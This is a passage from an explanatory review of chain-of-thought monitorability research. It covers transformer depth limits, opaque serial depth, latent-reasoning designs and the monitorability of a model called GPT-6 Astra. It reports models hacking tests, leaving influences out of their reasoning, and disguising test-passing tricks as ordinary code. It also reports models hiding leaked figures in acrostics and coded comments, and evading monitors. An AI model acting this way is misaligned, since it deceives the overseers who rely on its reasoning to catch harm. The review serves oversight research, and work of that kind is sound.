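| MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

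Written reasoning added 54 to 68 percentage points in mathematics but less than five on the two knowledge benchmarks. The gain was also larger on problems that needed more steps. On GSM8K problems with two or three calculations, the largest model got 54% right without reasoning and 95% with it. With four to six calculations, it got 18% and 92%. The gap remained when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the problems, so memorised answers do not explain it. The fall in the smallest model's programming score has no clear explanation. The programming benchmark is a poor test of a single pass, because even the short condition allowed 256 tokens.

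These results show that written steps helped these models with multi-step arithmetic, but not that the models needed them because of an expressivity limit. Kurtulush took the hypotheses from Chen and colleagues' theorem on chains of lookups, and acknowledges that the theorem would apply to these models only for prompts of more than $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens. The study labels the mathematics benchmarks "P-complete", but that term describes problems with inputs of unlimited size, whereas GSM8K problems take two to eight steps. A 64-layer network could in principle do six calculations in sequence. More likely, training had not taught the models to do those calculations reliably in one pass. Longer answers also give a model more computation, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of this from the benefit of reading back intermediate results.

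The models are also old. Redwood Research's measurements show that newer models do much more without written reasoning, so the scores are not reliable estimates of what current systems can do in one pass.

Kurtulush also describes parity as provably impossible for transformers at any scale and uses this to interpret the ARC-Challenge results. That claim is too strong, because Hahn's impossibility proof applies to hard attention and these models use softmax. Besides, the study had matched ARC-Challenge with sparse parity, which depends on only a few input bits and which transformers learn well, as Hahn and Rofin point out. When another language model classified the questions individually, it classified only 1.5% of them as sparse parity.

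### A claimed ceiling on reasoning depth

In a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) makes the much stronger claim that a transformer's width and number of layers set a maximum reasoning depth, beyond which accuracy collapses however the model is trained. Guo puts this maximum at 19 to 31 steps for twelve architectures and reports that fine-tuning on reasoning examples of ideal length recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy.

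If Guo's ceiling applies to written reasoning, it conflicts with Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of Turing machines and with the million-token Sudoku searches of Brösamle and Eckstein's twelve-layer model. If it applies only to a single forward pass, Liu and colleagues' networks count against it because they tracked 100 rearrangements with at most 16 layers. Guo could reply that this task has little true depth because its steps can be merged, but then we couldn't tell whether a problem is beyond the ceiling by counting its steps.

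Accuracy could also drop after 20 or 30 steps because uncorrected errors add up. At an error rate of 3% per step, a model would solve only about half of 23-step problems correctly, and better training could lower the error rate. Guo claims that accuracy falls faster than such independent errors would cause, but this could also happen if errors become more likely as the text grows.

The thesis also reports an unconditional lower bound for modular exponentiation, but the bound applies to constant-depth circuits whose gates can count modulo a prime. It does not extend to log-precision softmax transformers, because they can compute majority and these circuits cannot. Unless Guo's argument can be reconciled with the Sudoku and state-tracking results, a limit of 19 to 31 steps is not a sound basis for predicting what a model will be unable to do.

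## Does hard reasoning have to pass through readable text?

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that hard enough reasoning in today's transformers has to pass through text, which people can usually read. Their position paper has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations. They expect models to write out long reasoning, which would give a monitor something to read, whereas Guo predicts that models will fail at such reasoning.

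### The argument from necessity

The argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. *Premise:* A transformer can take only a bounded number of sequential steps in one forward pass, and results from its top layers can return to the bottom only as written tokens.
2. *Premise:* Some seriously harmful tasks take more sequential steps than that.
3. *Conclusion:* A model doing such a task must write some of its intermediate results into its chain of thought.
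4. *Premise:* By default, people can understand what models write there.
5. *Conclusion:* A monitor that reads the chain of thought can detect the harmful plan.

For a standard decoder, the first premise follows from how the layers are connected and needs no conjecture from complexity theory. Korbak and colleagues combine it with the claim about readability and call the result the externalised reasoning property. They are less sure that harmful tasks need so many steps. They think sabotage and a model secretly copying its weights to another computer probably do, but they call the general question open. They also do not claim that monitoring guarantees detection, since the text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

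Models also tend to write out reasoning that they could have done silently. For example, models that exploit a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack" in their chain of thought. They write this openly partly because developers usually reward reasoning models only for the final result, so nothing in training directly pushes the reasoning to look harmless. Korbak and colleagues do not know how many of monitoring's successes come from this habit and how many come from models needing to write out their reasoning. The difference matters because further training can remove the habit, but the need remains until developers change the architecture.

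### Counting the steps between tokens

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a number on the first premise. Counting layers would be too vague, because it is unclear whether a normalisation step is a layer of its own, or whether an attention layer is deeper than a simple multiplication by weights. They count gates in a circuit instead. A gate either combines two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of a network $f_\theta$ with $N$ parameters is

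$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{Length}(P),$$

where $C$ ranges over all circuits that compute $f_\theta$ with a number of gates polynomial in $N$, and $P$ over the paths through the circuit. The condition on size excludes circuits that simply look up the answer in an enormous table.

To define opaque serial depth, we mark some values in the computation, such as the tokens, as readable. Each readable value is a function of the readable values before it, and the opaque serial depth is the largest depth among these functions. For a model that writes one token at a time, this is the depth of a single forward pass at the maximum text length.

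Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound from the operations that the network actually performs:

1. Start at a readable value and find the operation that produced it.
2. Count 1 for a single gate, or $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ for a sum of $n$ numbers, since a circuit can add the numbers in pairs.
3. Do the same for each of the operation's inputs, working backwards until the next readable value, and add the largest total found among them.
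4. Repeat this for every readable value and take the maximum.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Layer | Operations on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply (1), ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply (1), add four numbers (2), ReLU (1) | 4 |
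| Output | multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

The same method works for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. Its vectors have 5,376 entries, so adding up one number per entry takes depth 13. A layer that attends to all $T$ tokens of the text has these parts:

| Part of the layer | Depth |
|---|---|
| Attention | $55 + 2\log_2 T$ |
| Feed-forward network | 32 |
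| Four normalisation steps | 76 |
| Two additions to the old vector | 2 |
| Whole layer | $165 + 2\log_2 T$ |

Only ten layers are of this kind. The other 52 attend to a fixed window of recent tokens, which gives each a depth of 185. Looking up the input token, the final normalisation and the output add 52 more:

$$52 \cdot 185 + 10\,(165 + 2\log_2 T) + 52 = 11322 + 20\log_2 T$$

At the maximum length of 128,000 tokens, the logarithm rounds up to 17 and the total is 11,662. Text length has little effect, since going from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens adds only 140. Normalisation, which only rescales vectors, makes up about 40% of a windowed layer's depth. Each step in this count is a single arithmetic operation, so the total amounts to far fewer than 11,662 steps of reasoning.

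Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates an upper bound on a model's depth from its code in a few seconds. It gives 14,856 for Gemma 3 27B, which is higher than a person would get by hand because the program misses some ways of merging operations. Depth does not depend only on a model's size. The program gives 4,096 for a model with 91 billion parameters, less than half its result for Gemma 3 12B. The larger model uses only 11 billion of its parameters for each token, and it has 28 layers, compared with 48 in Gemma 3 12B.

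### Redwood Research's version

The result depends heavily on which values count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the value alone. The other is to ask what training optimised the value for, since a value trained to imitate human writing is more likely to be readable than one trained only to be useful to later layers.

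Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, develop the idea about training into rules that developers can apply before they train a model. The authors, from Redwood Research, call a model's outputs natural-language-rooted if they meet three conditions:

- Pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material at this point, which may include code or images.
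- Developers have not since expanded the set of possible outputs, for example by adding new symbols without a meaning in human language.
- Developers have not modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data, such as an encoding of its internal vectors.

Training therefore must not adjust the tokens as if they were continuous internal values. Ordinary reinforcement learning is allowed, even if it garbles the text. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can know before training how legible a model's reasoning will be. A low depth on their scale therefore means that long reasoning must pass through tokens that began as human language but may no longer be understandable.

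They also use a different kind of gate, which may compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and allow at most $10^{26}$ gates. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ entries and a text of $S$ tokens, the depth is roughly

$$L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big).$$

Most of this depth comes from long sums. Each layer has three sums over about $d$ numbers, which take depth $\lceil \log_2 d\rceil$ each, and one in the feed-forward network over about $4d$ numbers, which takes $\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + 2$. Attention also needs a sum over the text's $S$ positions, which takes $\lceil \log_2 S\rceil$, and one over the 128 entries of a typical head, which takes 7. The remaining operations take about 8, so the constants add up to 17.

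Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, vectors of 1,152 entries and a maximum text length of 32,768 tokens. The formula gives a depth of $26 \times (44 + 15 + 17) = 1{,}976$. Sheffield and colleagues' more careful count is 73 for each of the 22 windowed layers, 79 for each of the other four and 32 for the output, or 1,954 in total. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for the same model is 4,490.

Both figures are valid upper bounds, but they are in different units. The expression $\text{ReLU}(a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2)$, with constant weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, has depth 3 on Brown-Cohen and colleagues' scale, which counts the multiplication, the addition and the ReLU separately. On the Redwood scale it has depth 1, because it is a function of two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Sheffield and colleagues also pack two 16-bit numbers into one 32-bit value and compute normalisation factors alongside other operations. So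 if one company reports a depth of 4,000 on the first scale and another reports 2,000 on the second, nobody can tell from these numbers which model is deeper. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated in the same way.

Even on a single scale, depth can mislead. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, a repeated normalisation procedure adds 12,200 to the depth on the Redwood scale. Each run takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so the procedure cannot do hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition of depth.

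### How many steps a harmful task needs

An upper bound on depth supports the first premise. If Gemma 3 27B's depth is at most 11,662, any computation that needs more depth must pass through a token. But applying this to a harmful task requires showing that no circuit of that depth and a reasonable size can do the task. Nobody can prove this for any realistic task, and even whether TC0 equals P is still open.

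Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore rely on widely believed conjectures, which imply that circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve a general planning problem: choosing a series of actions when the outcome of each is uncertain. This gives reason to expect that a network of limited depth will struggle to plan far ahead in one forward pass, but it does not establish how large a plan must be to require a depth greater than 11,662.

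Whether a task requires serial steps also depends on what the model learned in training. A circuit of almost no depth can output any one fixed plan, however long, by storing it. Serial steps become necessary only when a model has to work out a plan for circumstances its training did not prepare it for. Training may therefore do some of the serial work in advance. For example, developers can train a model to do several written steps in one forward pass without changing its opaque serial depth. Sheffield and colleagues also note that a shallow model trained on a deeper model's outputs might gain abilities it could not have developed by itself.

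A few thousand arithmetic operations in sequence allow a lot of computation. Redwood Research's tests showed how much models can do without writing out their reasoning, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do many more tasks this way than its predecessors. The length of such tasks, measured by how long they take humans, has doubled about once a year, while depth in open models has grown much more slowly. Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double only every three to four years if developers keep scaling up standard transformers. Models therefore seem to be making better use of the depth they have, and a bound on depth cannot show how much further this will go.

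Suppose someone did prove that a harmful task needs a depth of 50,000. Gemma 3 27B would have to split the computation into at least five stretches, with a token between each pair of consecutive stretches, so the depth argument guarantees only four tokens. Gemma's vocabulary has $2^{18}$ entries, so four tokens carry at most 72 bits, and a monitor could easily miss them in a transcript of thousands of tokens. A real task would probably leave a much longer trace, because models also use the text as working memory, but they can keep some of that memory in the vectors at earlier positions instead.

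### Whether necessary text is legible

Written steps can help a model even if they are arbitrary symbols, as in the swap problem. Korbak and colleagues expect something more readable because pre-training on human text gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do. They warn that much more reinforcement learning could weaken this tendency, and that rewarding reasoning for how it looks could make it a less accurate record of how the model decides. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that transformers could in theory hide information in ordinary text so well that no monitor could find it. They expect that fine-tuning a model to do this would eventually succeed.

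One test of legibility is to paraphrase a model's reasoning and check whether its answers get worse. They should if the model relies on a hidden code, because the paraphrase keeps only the ordinary meaning. According to Sheffield and colleagues, Anthropic ran a related experiment for Claude Mythos Preview, training a base model on either the original reasoning or paraphrases, and performance was similar. This is good evidence that the reasoning mostly works through its ordinary meaning. The experiment would not reveal a code used only rarely, because average performance would hardly change.

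Models sometimes evade a monitor when testers tell them to, but OpenAI judges that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning.

### Scoring what a monitor can infer

Guan and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), take a more direct approach. They let a model do a task, ask a monitor a question about what it did, and compare the monitor's answer with the truth. OpenAI now uses their tests on its own models and describes three types:

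- **Intervention:** The experimenters change the model's prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must judge whether the change influenced the answer.
- **Process:** The model solves a problem that has few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor must identify the steps it took.
- **Outcome property:** The experimenters can check some property of the result independently, such as whether a program cheats to pass its tests, and the monitor must predict this property.

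They summarise performance in a score called g-mean². In its simplest form, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses, the score is the share of true cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. It is called g-mean² because this product is the square of the two shares' geometric mean. A perfect monitor scores 1, and a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

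Intervention tests need a more complicated version, because nobody can tell whether a hint caused a particular answer or the model would have given it anyway. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the shares of runs that end in the hinted answer without and with the hint, where $p_1$ is the larger. The hint must then have influenced at least a fraction $R = (p_1 - p_0)/p_1$ of the hinted answers in runs with the hint. If the monitor flags a fraction $q$ of those answers, the score is

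$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \min\left(1, \frac{q}{R}\right) \times \sqrt{\text{TNR}_0 \cdot \text{TNR}_1}.$$

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) defines $\text{TNR}_0$ as the share of runs without the hint that the monitor does not flag. $\text{TNR}_1$ is the same share for runs in which the model saw the hint but did not give the hinted answer. Suppose a hint raises the share of hinted answers from 20% to 80%, so that $R$ is 0.75. If a monitor flags 30% of the runs in which the model saw the hint and gave the hinted answer, the first factor is $0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4$. If it does not flag 90% of the runs in each of the other two groups, its score is $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$.

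The g-mean² score can understate large differences in detection. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compares models that experimenters nudged implicitly with models explicitly told to act on the nudge. With explicit instructions, the share of influenced answers that the monitor caught rose by 46, 11 and 42 percentage points in three settings, but g-mean² rose by only 0.33, 0.01 and 0.34. Some models discussed the instruction in their reasoning but didn't follow it. The monitor flagged these runs, and they counted as false alarms in the score.

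According to OpenAI, Guan and colleagues found that scores generally rise as models write longer chains of thought. Monitors that read the reasoning also did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers. This fits the necessity argument but does not confirm it, because a longer text can contain more revealing remarks whether or not the model needed to write them. To separate the two explanations, experimenters have to check whether the model could have reached its answer without writing out its reasoning.

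### Omissions from reasoning that the model needs

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) made this check in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. Their main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tasks such as choosing among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's record. They kept only cases in which the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time when it had to answer immediately. They then removed one detail from the record, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much this lowered the model's rate of correct diagnoses when it reasoned in writing. Another language model judged whether the written reasoning about the full record had used that detail.

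The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never gave either as a reason. The judge agreed with human labels about 93–95% of the time, so its errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The reasoning also mostly left out the patient's sex and age in a second medical task with 48 possible diagnoses.

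The patient's sex influenced the answer mostly by changing what the model wrote, although the text did not mention the cause. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model instead needed to write about the laboratory values but took the patient's sex into account silently at the end. They used reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and found the point at which it had settled on an answer. They then added the sex to the record without changing the reasoning and made the model answer immediately. This produced only about 7% of the full effect, and about 14% for the thyroxine entry.

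These results contradict a simple version of the necessity argument, in which a monitor can rely on the chain of thought whenever the model needs one. A programming assistant might likewise need long reasoning to write a program, while a bias towards leaving a security flaw in it slightly affects many steps and is never mentioned. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work better when the thing being concealed itself requires many consecutive forward passes. They note that the model could still write about something else during those passes. They studied only harmless influences, in models with at most 31 billion parameters, and have not yet tested their prediction on dangerous behaviour.

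## How do recurrent and latent-reasoning designs change the argument?

The models that Bürger and colleagues studied had to write their reasoning down but still left things out. Some newer designs reduce the need to write it down. The necessity argument assumes that results from a network's top layers can return to the bottom only as tokens, which is true of the standard transformer but not of all neural networks. A design that also carries vectors from one step to the next can compute for longer between readable tokens, and how much longer depends on where the vectors go.

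### How depth grows in each design

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation between readable results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare designs by how it grows with the number of layers $L$, the vector size $d$ and the number of tokens $T$. Sheffield and colleagues add several newer designs. In the table, "one pass" means the depth of a single forward pass of a standard transformer, which is roughly proportional to $L(\log T + \log d)$.

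| Design | What carries unreadable results forward | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | nothing beyond the current pass | one pass |
| Recurrent network | a stored vector, updated at every token | proportional to $(L + T)\log d$ |
| Mamba and DeltaNet | a stored state with simpler updates | moderately more than one pass |
| Looped transformer | vectors that go through the same layers $k$ times | $k$ × one pass |
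| Continuous latent thoughts | the final vector of each reasoning step | number of steps × one pass |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | a vector passed along beside each token | up to number of tokens × one pass |
| Text diffusion, tokens only | nothing beyond the current revision | one pass |
| Text diffusion with vectors | vectors passed between revisions | number of revisions × one pass |
| Opaque memory | vectors kept from earlier conversations | no limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $d$ |

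In a standard transformer with $L$ layers, no path of computation has more than $L$ steps, however long the text is. A recurrent network updates a stored vector at every token, using the vector's previous value, so information can move to the next token without moving up a layer. With 60 layers and 100,000 tokens, the longest path has about 100,060 steps instead of 60.

Recurrence adds this much only if the updates have to happen one after another. Mamba and DeltaNet layers also update a stored state at each token when they generate text. But each update is a linear function of the old state, so a circuit can merge two updates into one. Merging neighbouring pairs repeatedly, as with the list of swaps, reduces a million updates to one in 20 rounds. For DeltaNet, merging means multiplying matrices, which makes each round deeper. Software usually runs the updates one at a time, but this doesn't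 change the depth, which is defined by the shallowest circuit of permitted size that computes the same function.

Looping multiplies depth by the number of loops. A 60-layer network that runs twice is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer one, so knowing only that a model is looped is little help in judging how much it can hide. In a design that Geiping and colleagues proposed in 2025, the number of loops can vary from token to token. Sheffield and colleagues think the most important figure to track for such models is the maximum depth used in practice.

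The same proposal includes a much deeper variant, in which different loops share stored keys and values. The first loop at a new position can then use what the last loop computed at the previous position. Because information passes from the top of the network to the bottom at every token, depth grows in proportion to the length of the text, even if each token takes only a few loops.

### One thousand latent steps

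COCONUT, which Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024, reasons without generating tokens. The model feeds the vector from its last layer back into the first layer as the next input and repeats this until it switches to answering in words.

Suppose a network the size of Gemma 3 1B reasoned in this way for 1,000 steps. One pass has a depth of 1,954 on the Redwood scale, so the whole chain would have a depth of nearly two million. If the same network wrote 1,000 ordinary tokens instead, it would do a similar amount of serial computation, but its opaque serial depth would still be 1,954 because a token separates each pass from the next. A latent step also preserves far more information than a token.

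Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this calculation depends on treating the vectors as unreadable. Researchers can sometimes translate a vector into its nearest vocabulary tokens with a method called the logit lens. If such translations were reliable, each latent step would count as readable and the depth would fall to that of one pass. Sheffield and colleagues' definition does not allow latent steps to count as readable. The vectors are outside the vocabulary that acquired meaning in pre-training, and training adjusts them directly to be more useful to later steps, which can make them unrecognisable to people.

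Their rule also covers less radical changes. Some researchers feed the model a weighted mixture of several possible tokens instead of choosing one. Others give it new symbols to reason with, like the abstract tokens in *Thinking Without Words*. Abstract tokens count as a chain of thought in the expressivity theorems, which allow any symbol, but on the Redwood scale 1,000 of them are as deep as 1,000 latent vectors. Sheffield and colleagues considered a rule that would be easier to apply, under which any output of only a few bits would count as readable, but it would treat abstract tokens as no more opaque than English.

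The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues published in 2026, is a harder case for the necessity argument. It writes ordinary tokens and also passes a continuous vector from each step to the next. Pre-training can teach it to write normal text, so a monitor would have a fluent chain of thought to read. But the model could do long calculations through the vectors without writing them down, so even clear text would not need to contain the reasoning.

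Such a model might still write down its plans out of habit. Sheffield and colleagues expect the habit to be much easier to lose when the model doesn't depend on it. Developers routinely put some pressure on models not to show bad reasoning, for example by changing the training when a monitor finds it. Under this pressure, a standard transformer that needs many serial steps for a plan still has to keep some of the plan in the text, but a latent reasoner could move all of it into the vectors.

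### Text diffusion and memory

A text diffusion model starts from a noisy or masked text and revises many tokens at once over a series of steps. In LLaDA and Dream, only tokens pass from one revision to the next, so depth stays at one pass however many revisions the model makes. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma also passes continuous vectors between revisions, which puts it in the same group as COCONUT.

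Low depth is less reassuring for diffusion models than for ordinary chains of thought. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that written reasoning often sets out an argument in order, and that a diffusion model may lose this order even at the same depth. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that the half-finished drafts will look garbled, especially after much reinforcement learning. But researchers at Google DeepMind argue that they can often work out what DiffusionGemma's vectors encode. Sheffield and colleagues value this research but predict that it will become less effective as models grow.

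Memory can create long chains of opaque computation even when each answer is short. If a model stores activation vectors, processes them in a later conversation and stores the result, the computation behind one memory can keep growing beyond any limit based on the size of the network or the length of one text. Notes in ordinary language don't have this effect, because each note is a readable result. Some designs update their own weights while they answer, and Sheffield and colleagues count this as opaque memory too. They find it less worrying than COCONUT unless training has optimised the updates for later use.

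Letting many recurrent models exchange vectors instead of text removes the readable messages between them. Sheffield and colleagues consider this change serious, but a measure of depth can miss it, because if the models already reason at great depth, the exchange may add little to the longest path. The paper therefore proposes a second measure, the total amount of computation in any group of models that no readable token separates.

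### Depth in open models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are still far from these extremes. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000 on the Redwood scale, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The hypothetical COCONUT model above, with only about a billion parameters, would be more than 100 times as deep as any of these open models.

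Developers have made models think for longer mainly by letting them write more, and have scaled depth much more slowly than size. Across open models, depth is roughly proportional to $N^{1/4}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters a model uses for each token. Under standard scaling laws, the optimal $N$ grows with the square root of training compute $C$, so depth should grow like $C^{1/8}$. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, which implies that depth grows about 22% a year ($5^{1/8} \approx 1.22$) and doubles in about three and a half years. This is an extrapolation from two empirical trends and a scaling law, and Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that developers may find it best to increase depth somewhat faster.

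Two recent Chinese models have much more depth per layer than the others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's extra depth comes from the repeated normalisation procedure described earlier, which handles too few numbers to hide any planning. Kimi-K3 uses a form of DeltaNet that adds depth and carries learned information from token to token. Sheffield and colleagues therefore find Kimi-K3 somewhat concerning, but probably less so than a model that reached the same depth by stacking more layers.

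### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique which improved the model's performance would also make it reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, recounts that an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development" identified the technique as recurrent depth, another name for looping. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people can't read.) Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

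Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki also expected chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

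Many critics were more worried about what might follow than about Astra itself. Several experts told Kahn that other companies would probably copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read the reasoning. According to *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI's Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but warned that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that when OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened.

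If Pachocki's figure is accurate and measures depth in roughly the way Sheffield and colleagues do, Astra cannot be anything like a model that reasons for 1,000 latent steps. The figure is less informative about smaller changes. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, and "within a factor of two" is compatible with no increase at all. GPT-4 is also an old comparison. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. At the rate seen in open models, growth of that size would take about three and a half to five and a half years.

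A model can also get better at reasoning silently without getting deeper. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on competition mathematics problems without letting it write any reasoning, and OpenAI published the results. Astra solved half of the problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. Even so, the result weakens the reassurance in Pachocki's reply. Hashim took the reply to mean that a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 must still write down much of its reasoning, but GPT-4's depth is a poor guide to how much a newer model can do silently.

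### Monitorability without instructions to hide

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. OpenAI did so for Astra. In its *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, OpenAI lists the fact that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the most important about the launch.

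For the main tests, OpenAI used the method of Guan and colleagues and did not ask Astra to hide anything. The monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answers, or everything. OpenAI compared the models' g-mean² scores at several reasoning lengths.

When the monitor had access only to the chain of thought, its scores were lower for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Astra's scores were also lower at most lengths when the monitor was given everything. OpenAI attributes most of the chain-of-thought gap to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also produced more empty or nearly empty chains of thought.

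The apparent size of the loss depends on whether one compares the models at the same effort setting or at the same reasoning length. At medium effort, Astra wrote much less than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored lower on almost every test. At equal length, the gap largely closed for longer reasoning in three sets of tests, which covered sabotage, impossible coding tasks and health questions with missing evidence. The equal-length comparison is better for testing whether Astra's words have become less informative. But the equal-effort gap is the relevant one for someone running a monitor, because they get whatever reasoning the model produces at a given setting.

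The length of Astra's reasoning only partly explains why it is harder to monitor. On tests of destructive actions, and on health questions that included a patient's opinion, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. The added information changed Astra's answers there, but its reasoning left out that influence and gave what looked like an independent justification. Bürger and colleagues found the same kind of omission in a small standard transformer, so it does not require recurrence. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra was also harder to monitor at short reasoning lengths. It tended to describe a trick for passing the tests as ordinary code organisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote openly that it was bypassing a constraint.

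Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol when the monitor saw only actions and final answers, but only part of the difference reflected an improvement. On two sets of questions, Astra's final answers more often mentioned the hint or opinion that had influenced them. In a sabotage test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored higher because it hid them less skilfully. It usually put them in conspicuous coded comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image captions.

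In separate adversarial tests, Astra was generally better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors.

### Whether recurrence caused the decline

Astra's written reasoning got shorter, it could solve harder problems without writing any, and most of the lost monitorability returned when it wrote more. This is what one would expect if greater depth had let Astra do more work without writing it out. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but they consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant cause.

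Other changes would produce the same pattern. Better pre-training could let a network of the same depth do more in one pass, and reinforcement learning could reward brevity. Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in many ways, so comparing the two models cannot separate these explanations. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture did not cause Astra's greater ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought when told to, but that conclusion does not automatically extend to the shorter reasoning in the ordinary tests.

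OpenAI researchers studied the possible causes more generally in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026). They measured how well models reason without writing it out and how well they control their chain of thought, using both as imperfect proxies for monitorability. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, as the critics had feared. So did lower perplexity after pre-training, which means that a model predicts text better. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could make it easier for a model to control its chain of thought. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

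The finding about perplexity supports Pachocki's prediction that monitoring would get harder even without new architectures. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning, and adds that architectural improvements such as looping can increase this ability. The post calls on all leading companies to publish how perplexity and this ability are related in their models. Because pretraining itself aims to lower perplexity, a ban on recurrence would remove only one source of the problem.

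To find out how much looping contributed to Astra's decline, OpenAI would have to train two models that differ only in whether they loop, and run the monitorability tests on both. Astra's September scores are also for a model that already has a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

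## What can a monitor built from a transformer verify?

GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor in OpenAI's tests of Astra, is itself a transformer, so the limits on a single forward pass apply to it. If it must answer in one pass, it probably cannot work out the final order of five objects after an arbitrarily long list of swaps. But it can check a solution it is given in one pass if the solution includes every intermediate order.

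### Finding and checking

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which checking a solution is much easier than finding it. The problem is to find the only assignment of true and false values that makes a Boolean formula true. A program can check a proposed assignment by confirming that every variable has one value and every clause is true. But no randomised program can find the assignment in polynomial time for all such formulas unless the classes RP and NP are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

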